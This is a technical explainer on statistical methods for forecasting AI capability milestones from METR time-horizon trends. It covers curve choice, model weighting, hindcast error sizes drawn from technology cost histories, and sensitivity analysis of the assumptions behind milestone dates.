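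Seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The confidence interval extended well below 200 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the plateau. Eleven days after the paper, METR published a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a lower confidence limit of 5.3 hours. This horizon was measured on TH1.1, where GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on TH1. Raising the ceiling by 55% to account for the change brings it to about 5.2 hours, just below that lower limit. By November the longest horizons were eight times the original ceiling. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the paper first in a list of premature predictions that a trend would flatten, ahead of years of forecasts that growth in solar power was about to stop.

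The fitting method helps explain the early plateau. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, overestimating GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon by a factor of two adds 29 to the total error, while underestimating GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by a factor of two adds about 4,700. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few AI models. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR's line was fitted to minimise a different error.

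The paper also proposes a more elaborate curve that multiplies two sigmoids, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for the gains from training it to reason. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point. In their fit, the inflection points are in November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. This curve stays close to METR's long-run projection until July 2026 and then flattens, unless a new breakthrough adds another sigmoid. There is no sign of that flattening in the 110-day doubling time reported in November. Ge and colleagues were arguing only that exponential forecasts are fragile, not offering a forecast of their own. The version for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still puts the first curve's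 inflection point in the past.

Growth could still plateau later, and current data could hardly show it. A sigmoid with ceiling *L* equals the exponential it started from multiplied by 1 − *h*/*L*, where *h* is the horizon on the sigmoid. At a horizon of 27 hours, a ceiling of 270 hours lowers the curve by 10%, or 0.15 doublings, and a ceiling of 100 hours lowers it by 27%, or 0.45 doublings. Both reductions are within the error of a single horizon estimate. If the original exponential doubles every 110 days, the 270-hour ceiling delays a 167-hour milestone by four and a half months, and with the 100-hour ceiling AI models never reach it. METR does not fit a sigmoid because small differences in the early data produce wildly different ceilings.

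### Choosing the weights

An average over curves needs a weight for each one. Equal weights are simple and do not favor a curve that fits well by luck, but the average then depends on which curves the analyst includes. Adding a second accelerating curve nearly identical to the first increases the weight on acceleration without any new evidence. Analysts can reduce this problem by dividing the weight first among growth patterns, such as steady growth, acceleration and a plateau, and then among the curves that represent each pattern.

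Information criteria set the weights from the fit. The most common is Akaike's (AIC):

$$\text{AIC}_i = 2k_i - 2\ln L_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}$$

*L*ᵢ is the probability (strictly, the likelihood) of the data under fitted curve *i*, *k*ᵢ is the number of fitted parameters, including the size of the scatter, and Δᵢ is the curve's AIC minus the lowest AIC in the set. Each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC, so it has to improve the fit enough to offset that.

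In the six-model example, the quadratic has the lower AIC by 1.3 and gets 66% of the weight. But AIC is meant for large samples, and the usual correction for small ones adds 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), where *n* is the number of AI models. The correction is 12 for the line and 40 for the quadratic, which leaves the quadratic with almost no weight. The BIC, which penalises each parameter by ln *n*, gives the quadratic 68%. Because these three standard formulas disagree so much, the weights depend more on the choice of formula than on the evidence.

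Scores on held-out data need no explicit penalty for complexity, since a curve that fits noise will predict badly. Moss used one called ELPD-LOO, which estimates the sum of the log probabilities a model assigns to each result when that result is left out of the fit. His four curves differed by at most about 6 points. Using that difference directly to weight the curves would give odds of *e*⁶, or about 400 to 1, for the best over the worst. On the data with older AI models added, the largest difference was about 3 points, which would give odds of 20 to 1. These odds are far too extreme, because most of the thousands of task results in the score carry little information about the shape of the trend.

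Stacking uses held-out predictions differently. It chooses the weights whose combined forecast would have done best:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_j \ln\left(\sum_i w_i\, p_i(y_j)\right)$$

where *p*ᵢ(*y*ⱼ) is the probability density that curve *i* gave to held-out result *j*. Suppose curve A gave three new AI models' horizons densities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and curve B gave them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Stacking gives A 52% of the weight. Without the third AI model, A would get 100%. For a milestone date, the held-out results should again come from the newest AI models, and the forecast should look as far ahead as possible. Few trends have enough releases for that, so stacked weights can change completely with one new result.

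Analysts therefore have to set much of the weighting by judgement, and they should publish the numbers, as the AI Futures Project did with its 45%, so that they can be revised when new evidence arrives. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's report on Anthropic to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up in November 2026. The median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would prefer to its best human researchers, became February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median moved later, because this ruled out many futures with faster growth.

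Filtering gives each simulated future a weight of one or zero, so it can leave few futures to work with. Here, even the most aggressive of the group's earlier forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Such a low figure can mean that the simulation is wrong, and the surviving futures may then match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for such faults but reached no firm conclusions. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

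### Combining the dates

Once each curve has a weight *w*ᵢ, a mean date *m*ᵢ and a standard deviation *s*ᵢ, the variance of the combined date has two parts:

$$\text{variance} = \sum_i w_i s_i^2 + \sum_i w_i (m_i - \bar{m})^2$$

where *m̄* is the weighted average date. The first sum is the uncertainty within the curves, which remains even if the analyst knows the right shape. The second is the disagreement between them.

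Moss's three crossing curves, weighted equally, can serve as an example. Dividing the width of each 95% interval by 3.92 gives an approximate standard deviation. For the one-month milestone, the standard deviations are 3.6 months for the linear trend, 4.8 for the quadratic and 5.1 for the power law, and their squares average 20.8. The mean dates are 6 months after, 4 months before and 2 months before the overall average, and the squares of these differences average 18.7.

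| | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average date | March 2028 | December 2030 |
| Variance within curves (months squared) | 20.8 | 111.1 |
| Variance between curves (months squared) | 18.7 | 180.2 |
| Combined standard deviation | 6.3 months | 17.1 months |
| Share of variance between curves | 47% | 62% |

Disagreement between the curves' predicted dates alone gives a standard deviation of 4.3 months for the one-month target and 13.4 months for the 125-year target. If each curve's dates are treated as normally distributed, the combined 95% interval runs from March 2027 to February 2029 for the one-month target and from June 2028 to May 2033 for the 125-year target. Both intervals are much wider than those from the linear trend alone.

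The average depends on which curves are included and how they are weighted. Moss gives the example of someone who is sure that growth is faster than exponential and splits the weight equally between the quadratic and the power law. For the 125-year milestone, that moves the average to March 2030 and cuts the standard deviation to 12 months, almost none of which comes from disagreement between the curves. Giving half the weight to the linear trend and a quarter to each of the others moves the average to May 2031. An analyst should publish the date for each curve next to the average so that readers can apply their own weights.

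### Curves that never reach the target

The calculation above leaves out the saturating curve because it never reaches the target and so has no date to average. Leaving it out makes the forecast conditional on AI models reaching the target, which readers may not realize unless they are told. Replacing "never" with a distant year such as 2100 is no better, because the average then depends on the year chosen.

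It is better to report the chance of never reaching the target separately and use percentiles to describe the forecasts that do reach it. If the saturating curve gets a quarter of the weight and never reaches the target, the overall median is the date by which two thirds of the other forecasts have reached it, because two thirds of 75% is 50%. On Moss's figures, this moves the median from March 2028 to June 2028 for the one-month target, and from November 2030 to November 2031 for the 125-year target. The 95% interval has no upper end, because "never" has more than 2.5% of the probability. The analyst can still give the chance of reaching the target by a given year.

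A quarter is an arbitrary weight for a plateau. Alexander suggests a default for trends whose causes nobody understands, known as Lindy's law, which assumes that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted *T* years, the chance that it changes within the next *t* years is

$$\frac{t}{T + t}$$

Counting from 2019, the trend has lasted seven years, so the chance that it changes within two years is 22%. If it doubles every 110 days from 27 hours, the chance that it changes before reaching 167 hours is 10%, and before reaching 125 years, 36%. If we count from the speed-up at the start of 2024 instead, those last two chances rise to about 21% and 58%. All of these are upper limits on the weight for a plateau below the target, because the trend could also speed up, or slow down and still reach the target.

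## Taking error sizes from past forecasts of technology

The intervals described so far take their error sizes from the fit, so they are too narrow if the trend can change in ways the fit does not allow for. An alternative is to use technologies with longer histories, extrapolate each one's trend from many points in its past, and measure how far off the extrapolations were. Those errors include the effects of trends speeding up or stalling.

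*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimated the size of forecast errors for the costs of 53 technologies. It cites earlier forecasting research in which intervals based on a curve's fit to past data turned out too narrow.

### Forecasting from every past year

Farmer and Lafond started with yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most of these are chemicals, but the set also includes transistors, solar panels, milk and beer. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 yearly values.

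1. Choose a technology and a year, and hide all later data.
2. Take the five most recent yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost. Their average is the estimated drift, and their standard deviation is the estimated volatility.
3. Start from the latest cost and add the drift once for each year ahead, up to 20 years.
4. Subtract the forecast from the actual value and divide the error by the volatility.
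5. Repeat for every year and every technology with enough data.

This produced 6,391 forecasts. Dividing the errors by volatility makes them comparable. A 10% error is large for milk, whose yearly changes have a standard deviation of about 2%, but small for DRAM memory chips, for which it is about 38%.

### The two parts of the error

The statistical model behind the method is a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* the true drift and *n* a random shock with standard deviation *K*, then

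$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_{t+1}$$

Each shock is permanent, so after a year of unusually fast progress, the technology continues from its new level instead of returning to its old path.

A forecaster who estimates the drift from the last *m* changes, and calls the estimate *μ̂*, predicts a value of *y*ₜ + *μ̂τ* for *τ* years ahead. Subtracting this from the actual value gives

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_{t+i}$$

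The sum contains *τ* independent future shocks, each with variance *K*², so its variance is *τK*². An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the drift error by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

$$\text{variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Accumulated shocks contribute more to the forecast error than error in the estimated drift does, until the forecast horizon exceeds the number of years the data cover. More past data reduces only the drift error.

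As with the fitted line, the multiplier for an interval comes from Student's *t* distribution, here with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom.

### How well the formula matched

The actual squared errors grew with the forecast span almost as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond put this down to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of fast progress tends to precede another. They let a fraction *θ* of each year's shock carry over into the next year. If *B* is the bracket in the formula above, *τ* + *τ*²/*m*, the carry-over replaces it with

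$$\frac{B\left[(1+\theta)^2 - 2\theta/m\right] - 2\theta}{1+\theta^2}$$

Setting *θ* = 0.63 gives neighbouring changes a correlation of 0.45. With this value, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well over nearly the whole range from 1 to 20 years. For long spans and long histories, this correlation makes intervals about 1.4 times as wide.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit those same errors. Averaging separate estimates for each technology gave only 0.25, and at that value the predicted errors were still too small. The higher value may be compensating for something else, such as drifts that change over time. Still, a single value fit the errors across 53 technologies and 20 forecast spans, and the pattern held when they removed half the technologies at random.

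The choice of technologies also used some hindsight, because a forecaster halfway through a technology's history could not have known whether its cost would fall significantly over the whole record. The 13 excluded technologies include nuclear power, whose cost rose. Errors could therefore be larger for a technology chosen only because it is improving now.

### An AI example

The same method can be applied to time horizons by replacing the logarithm of cost with doublings. Suppose, for illustration, that the longest horizon has grown by an average of 1.9 doublings a year over five yearly changes, with a standard deviation of 0.8. For a forecast three years ahead, the bracketed term is 3 + 9/5 = 4.8. Multiplying its square root, 2.19, by 0.8 gives a standard error of 1.75 doublings. An 80% range with four degrees of freedom extends 1.53 standard errors each way, or ±2.7 doublings. At 1.9 doublings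 a year, that is about ±1.4 years of progress.

| Years ahead | Central gain (doublings) | 80% range (doublings) | Range in years of progress | Share of variance from the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | ±1.3 | ±0.7 | 17% |
| 3 | 5.7 | ±2.7 | ±1.4 | 38% |
| 5 | 9.5 | ±3.9 | ±2.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 19 | ±6.7 | ±3.5 | 67% |

Setting *θ* to 0.63 widens the three-year range to about ±3.3 doublings, or ±1.8 years, although the corrected formula is only approximate with so few changes.

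Dividing by 1.9 treats the error as the same size at every date, but it grows with time. For a target 5.7 doublings away, the chance that the horizon is above the target reaches 10% after 1.9 years and 90% after 5.1 years. The 80% range for the date therefore runs from 1.1 years before the central estimate to 2.1 years after it. (The first crossing would come slightly earlier, because a random walk can reach the target and then fall back.)

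Using quarterly data improves the estimate of the volatility but not of the drift. Twenty quarterly changes with a standard deviation of 0.4 give the drift the same standard error as the five yearly ones, because the drift still depends only on the first and last horizons. The better volatility estimate narrows the range to ±2.3 doublings. But errors in measuring the horizons are as large in a quarterly change as in a yearly one, and in some quarters no AI model sets a record.

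### A random walk or a straight line

A straight-line regression forecasts from the fitted line and treats any gap from it as temporary, while a random walk forecasts from the latest result. If this year's best AI model is one doubling above the line, the regression predicts that next year's will be back on the line, and the random walk predicts that it will still be one doubling above.

The difference has a large effect on the interval. The example has six yearly horizons, which give five changes. If the horizons deviate independently from a straight line, each change combines two deviations, so a standard deviation of 0.8 for the changes implies one of 0.57 for the deviations. The regression's 80% prediction interval is then ±1.5 doublings at three years, compared with ±2.7 for the random walk. At ten years it is ±2.8, compared with ±6.7.

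The evidence from other technologies favours the random walk. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, using regressions that treated gaps from the trend as temporary. Farmer and Lafond report that those short-term forecasts were on average less accurate than their own, though most of their series were too short to test formally which description is correct.

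For time horizons, measurement error is a reason to prefer something in between. If METR overestimates one AI model's horizon, the independent part of that error does not carry over to the next model. This part was 0.38 doublings in the earlier five-point example. Each yearly change includes two such errors, which would account for 45% of the variance of the yearly changes here, and the random-walk formula would wrongly treat them as permanent. Separating them from the true shocks narrows the three-year range from ±2.7 to about ±2.2 doublings.

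A recent result allows a rough comparison of the two ranges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes on TH1 when it came out in February 2025. At 1.9 doublings a year, the central forecast for 20 November 2026 is 9.7 hours. The random walk's 80% range is 2.6 to 35 hours, and a regression range with the same centre is 4 to 24 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a different suite, which only the random-walk range contains. Because the suites differ and the random walk's volatility is invented, this illustrates the difference in width more than it tests either method.

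### Production instead of time

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the method to experience curves. On an experience curve, also called Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If *X* is the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production and *σ* is the volatility that remains after accounting for production, the error formula becomes

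$$\text{variance} = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\left(\sum_{\text{future}} X\right)^2}{\sum_{\text{past}} X^2}\right)$$

If production grows at a constant rate, the fraction equals *τ*²/*m*, and the formula is the same as before.

Lafond and colleagues compared experience curves with time trends on 51 technologies. The experience curve did only slightly better, even though they gave it the actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. Cumulative production adds up many years of output, so it usually grows smoothly and adds little information beyond the date. *The structure of technological learning*, which studies equipment that makes hydrogen from water, finds that equally defensible ways of structuring an experience curve give materially different cost projections, even with the same assumed learning rate.

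For AI, the closest equivalent of production is probably the computing power used in training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts its growth at four- to sixfold a year for frontier models since 2010. While that growth stays steady, a forecast based on computing power will give about the same date as one based on time. If growth in the logarithm of computing power halved, the example's central estimate of the gain over three years would fall from 5.7 to 2.85 doublings, with an 80% range of about ±2.3. This assumes that computing power causes the progress, but Lafond and colleagues warn that nobody has established the corresponding causal link between production and cost.

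Little public data is available to fit such a curve. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found that only seven of 62 AI models had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon in the public record. Developers had not disclosed enough to estimate training computation for any of the sample's closed models from 2026.

### Tests against expert forecasts

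Meng and colleagues (2021) compared extrapolation with expert judgment for six energy technologies, including solar panels, wind power and nuclear electricity, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They produced forecasts from various past years and checked them against 2019 costs. The ranges from time trends and experience curves contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. These were 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges, and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

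The extrapolated forecasts were still biased. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost, so progress was faster than predicted. Meng and colleagues think new policies and market forces probably changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies are not six independent tests, because the same change pushed most of the errors in one direction.

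Wind power shows how far a technology's costs can depart from their past trend. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, estimates that onshore wind costs recently fell by 35% to 46% for each doubling of experience, two to four times the long-run rate. Actual costs fell below even the figures that experts surveyed in 2015 had given a 10% chance. Forecasts of solar costs were also too high. According to the trade publication pv magazine, about half of a recent study's projections for 2050 were at or above current prices.

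Energy forecasts were too pessimistic, but Farmer and Lafond found a slight bias the other way over their longest spans, where progress tended to be slower than forecast. They found no significant bias up to 11 years. The energy results alone therefore don't justify moving every AI date earlier.

Experts may be more useful for classifying a technology. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex and customised a design is, and the learning rate then comes from data on similar technologies. In a later check on three energy technologies, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Overlap is a weaker test than coverage, because a very wide range will usually overlap with the outcome.

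### Hindcasts on AI benchmarks

David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), an early hindcast for AI, fitted benchmark scores against the computing power used in training and extrapolated to models trained with ten times as much. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but 18 points on individual tasks. In the earlier example, where the best score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, an error of 6 points near the middle of the curve equals about two months of progress, and 18 points equals more than six months. A milestone based on an average over many tasks is therefore easier to date than one based on a single task.

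Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods on 38 AI models and six benchmarks, including difficult science questions and competition mathematics. The simpler methods fit an S-shaped curve directly to the scores of frontier models only. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, so the errors are a poor guide to those of a forecast several years ahead. In a random walk, accumulated shocks alone make the typical error over three years 4.2 times the error over two months. Epoch AI's later comparison of growth curves looked six months ahead, and the typical three-year error in a random walk is 2.4 times the six-month error.

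Kwa and colleagues provide a longer test, which extrapolates a trend backwards. When the very short tasks added for older models are excluded, the time horizon of AI models from 2023 to 2025 doubled every 172 days. Extending that trend back from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes on TH1 gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.8 seconds in February 2019. The measured horizon was two seconds, so the error was 1.3 doublings over four years. For a trend estimated from two yearly changes with a volatility of 0.8, the random-walk formula gives a standard error of 2.8 doublings over that span. The smaller actual error is reassuring, but this is one case, and METR could choose the very short tasks after seeing the later trend.

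Other forecasts include an interval for the slope but no hindcast of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one capability scale and found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, that interval gives a gain of 1.35 to 2.0 units. This range covers error in the drift but not the shocks that will accumulate over that period. Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive and note that the trend may already have changed.

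### From hardware costs to AI scores

The case for using these results is that an AI forecast takes little from other technologies. Its drift and volatility come from AI's own record, and only the way errors grow with time, and perhaps the value of *θ*, comes from elsewhere. That pattern of error growth held for products as different as milk and transistors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that extrapolation did reasonably well for Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

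Past error sizes may not apply to AI forecasts, partly because time horizons are improving faster than any technology in the data. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of those technologies, halved about 1.2 times a year. Time horizons double 1.9 times a year in the example and 3.3 times at the pace reported in November 2026. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies were also more volatile. For the five fastest, the table shows the ratio of volatility to the yearly rate of improvement and what that ratio would mean for the three-year AI forecast.

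| Technology | Volatility divided by yearly improvement | 80% range for the AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.48 | ±1.6 years |
| Hard disks | 0.55 | ±1.9 years |
| Laser diodes | 0.81 | ±2.7 years |
| DRAM memory | 0.84 | ±2.8 years |
| DNA sequencing | 0.99 | ±3.3 years |

The ratio in the example is 0.42, lower than for any of these, so ±1.4 years may be too narrow. With only five yearly changes, low volatility can easily arise by chance.

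The unit of measurement is a more serious problem. Analysts can adjust dollars for inflation, but AI researchers keep replacing their benchmarks. Costa compared seven AI models on TH1 and TH1.1 and found that one doubling on the old suite equaled about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Converting the example to the new suite would raise its drift from 1.9 to 2.3 doublings a year without any change in the AI models. The cost data have a milder form of this problem, since a modern television differs from an old one. Farmer and Lafond expect better units would have reduced their errors.

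Analysts working with percentage scores must also choose a scale. For six AI models tested on both MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.98 using the log-odds of the scores but 1.98 using their ordinary logarithms. An error size taken from one scale therefore cannot be used on the other.

There is also no large collection of independent AI trends to check the formula against. In Costa's record, 73% of the quantitative results come from METR's TH1.1 programme, and the whole record is only as diverse as one drawn equally from about two sources. Costa recommends fixing the data and the scoring rule before running a hindcast, so that the analyst cannot adjust them after seeing the errors. Lafond and colleagues took most of their hardware data from published work on experience curves, which probably overrepresents technologies that improved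 steadily.

Finally, AI systems can speed up the research that produces their successors, unlike products such as polystyrene. If that feedback is strong, AI progress could deviate from its trend more than past technologies did, mostly by reaching milestones early. The random-walk range is still a useful check on a regression interval. If the regression interval is much narrower, the analyst needs a reason to believe that AI progress is steadier than progress in transistors was, or that most of the variation in the data is measurement error.

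## Ranking the assumptions by how far they move the date

How much an assumption matters depends on how sensitive the date is to it and how wrong it could be. By the date formula, one extra doubling makes the date in the running example 131 days later, and each day added to the doubling time makes it about five days later.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At a doubling time of 218 days, a one-month horizon was eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years, eight times the 0.6 years added by halving the horizon. But a single horizon can be wrong by a factor of two, whereas their interval for the doubling time extends only about 19% each way. A 19% error adds 0.9 years, so at realistic error sizes the doubling time moves the date about one and a half times as far as the horizon does.

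### Changing one assumption at a time

The simplest procedure is to set one input to a low value and then a high value, keeping the others at baseline, and record the date each value gives. This is repeated for every input, and the inputs with the widest gap between their two dates rank highest. The low and high values should be equally extreme for every input, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Otherwise, the ranking partly reflects which inputs the analyst gave more extreme values.

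This procedure misses what happens when several assumptions change together. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) provides an example in its figures for Claude Opus 4.6. If a date is extrapolated from that model's published horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, dropping the public tasks would delay it by 97 days, correcting for noise in the human task times by 85, and fitting one slope for all AI models by 68. These delays add up to 250 days, but making all three changes at once would delay the date by only 144.

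### Running every combination

A multiverse analysis lists the defensible options at each step and runs every combination. The three choices above give eight. The table shows the horizon of Opus 4.6 under each, with the delay relative to the published figure in brackets. (METR's percentages imply the two uncorrected shared-slope horizons.)

| Slope | Noise in human times | All tasks | Private tasks only |
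|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each AI model | Uncorrected | 11 h 59 min (baseline) | 7 h 11 min (97 days) |
| Separate for each AI model | Corrected | 7 h 38 min (85 days) | 5 h 20 min (153 days) |
| Shared | Uncorrected | 8 h 21 min (68 days) | 5 h 46 min (138 days) |
| Shared | Corrected | 7 h 51 min (80 days) | 5 h 36 min (144 days) |

The delays don't add up because a shared slope already avoids much of the bias that the noise correction removes.

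Three fitting windows, two task suites, three rules for choosing AI models and four growth curves already give 72 combinations. Some make no sense and should be left out. For instance, an analyst can't drop the shortest tasks and still start the trend in 2019, because GPT-3 fails all the others.

The share of combinations that give a date before 2028 isn't the probability of reaching the milestone before 2028, because it weights every combination equally, however implausible, and changes if a near-copy of one option is added. A multiverse analysis also can't measure the effect of an assumption that all the combinations share, such as the accuracy of the longest task times.

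### Splitting the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the date among the inputs. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws many random combinations and calculates the date for each. For an input *X*ᵢ and a date *Y*, the two usual indices are

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\text{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{E\left[\text{Var}(Y \mid X_{\text{others}})\right]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

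*S*ᵢ is the share of the variance that *X*ᵢ explains by itself. *T*ᵢ also includes its interactions with other inputs, and equals the share that would remain if the analyst knew every input except *X*ᵢ.

The eight results above are enough for a small example, if each option has a probability of one half.

| Choice | Delay when changed alone | *S* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 97 days | 63% | 65% |
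| Noise correction | 85 days | 18% | 30% |
| Slope | 68 days | 6% | 18% |

The three choices seemed to affect the date by similar amounts when changed one at a time. According to the sensitivity indices, however, whether to include the public tasks matters far more than the other two, because dropping those tasks shortens the horizon whatever the analyst decides about the others. The choice of slope makes little difference once the analyst has corrected for the noise.

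The results depend on the probabilities the analyst assigns, and the standard method assumes that the inputs are independent, which they often aren't for a milestone date. If a benchmark's long tasks are unusually easy, the latest horizon will be too long and the trend too steep, and both errors make the date too early. In the running example, METR's intervals for the horizon and the doubling time each contribute a standard deviation of about 70 days. The combined standard deviation is 98 days if the errors are independent, but 120 days if their effects on the date have a correlation of 0.5.

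The variance of the date also stops being useful if some simulated trends never reach the target. The analyst can instead split the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether AI models reach the target by the end of 2028.

### METR's analysis of the one-month date

Kwa and colleagues applied the one-at-a-time approach to the date when frontier models reach a 50% horizon of 167 hours. Their plot has a row for each source of error. For each row, they made 10,000 random changes to the data and recorded the resulting dates, so the row shows a distribution instead of two values. The box covers the middle half of the dates, and the whiskers extend to the 10th and 90th percentiles.

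| Row | What changes |
|---|---|
| Tasks | A random resample of the tasks |
| Runs | A random resample of the attempts at each task |
| AI models | A random resample of the models in the trend |
| Weighting and regularization | Ten combinations of task weights and penalties on steep curves |
| Noise in human times | A random factor, drawn from the observed spread, multiplies each task time |
| Recent trend | Only AI models from 2024 and 2025 enter the fit |

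The central date was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. The paper's introduction gives that range as mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its discussion gives mid-2028 to mid-2030, which matches the two-year width.

It also fits the paper's other figures better. If horizons double every 207 days and reach the target in mid-2029, they were about 7.4 doublings short of it when o3 came out in April 2025. To reach it in mid-2030 instead, they would have to double every 8.4 months, and to reach it in mid-2031, every ten months. Kwa and colleagues thought it improbable that horizons would double much more slowly than every eight months.

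Fitting the trend to only 2024 and 2025 moves the date most. It puts about half of the probability between late 2026 and the end of 2027, roughly two years before the central date. That shift is as large as the whole 80% range, so the choice of years could matter as much as the other errors combined, although this row contains only seven frontier models.

METR reported that noise in the human times had minimal impact. Independent errors partly average out across tasks, and the remainder adds little to a wide range because the squares of the ranges add, not the ranges themselves. For example, a source with a range of six months and one with a range of 24 months give a combined range of less than 25 months. No row includes an error in the human times that is shared across tasks.

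The ranking can also go out of date. Regularization hardly affected the trend in 2025, but it mattered by METR's March 2026 correction because the strongest AI models were then near the limit of what the task suite could measure.

Kwa and colleagues also tried methods outside the plot, including one that gave AI models partial credit instead of marking each run as a success or a failure. This raised the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about one hour to nearly two. They think partial credit overstates the horizons of recent models, because averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time.

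The plot also leaves out future changes in the trend and transfer to real work, which Kwa and colleagues consider the source of most of their uncertainty. If "most" means more than half of the variance, the full 80% range is at least 1.4 times as wide as the one they calculated, or at least about 2.8 years instead of two. The two-year range describes when the fitted trend reaches one month on tasks like METR's, and is too narrow for a forecast about software work in general.

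### Adding a gap between test tasks and other work

The date formula can also account for transfer from the test tasks to other work. If horizons on the work of interest are *G* times shorter than on the test tasks and grow at the same rate, the milestone comes log₂ *G* doubling times later, just as it would if the target were *G* times as long.

METR found in 2025 that horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program by clicking on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. That is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about 700 to 870 days at 131 days per doubling. Adding this delay moves the one-month date from September 2027 to between August 2029 and January 2030. Visual computer use was also about two years behind in METR's plot of the two trends.

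The gap is similar for a physical task. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software tasks. That is a factor of about 60, or about six doublings.

Kwa and colleagues scored each of METR's longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Each extra point lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. On METR's typical success curve, a fall from 50% to 42% equals about 0.54 doublings, or 71 days. The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the relation held that far, the milestone would come roughly 410 to 840 days later. This estimate is rough because none of the tasks scored above 8 and the raters chose signs they expected to trouble current AI models.

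More recent comparisons with real work also show a large gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, equivalent to delays of about 660 and 700 days. However, Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the AI models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so part of the gap may be an error in that conversion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. This pass-or-fail result supports the existence of a gap but gives no value for *G*.

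*G* can also be below 1, which makes the date earlier. In March 2026, Cotra thought AI agents already had horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a C compiler. That is at least three doublings above the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6, or a lead of about 400 days.

All these delays assume that the gap stays constant. If horizons on the other work double every *D*′ days instead of every *D*, and *N* doublings remain on the test tasks, then

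$$\text{delay} = D'\left(N + \log_2 G\right) - D N$$

With a 50-fold gap and the same 131-day doubling time, the delay is about two years. If the other work has a doubling time of 200 days, the delay is about four years.

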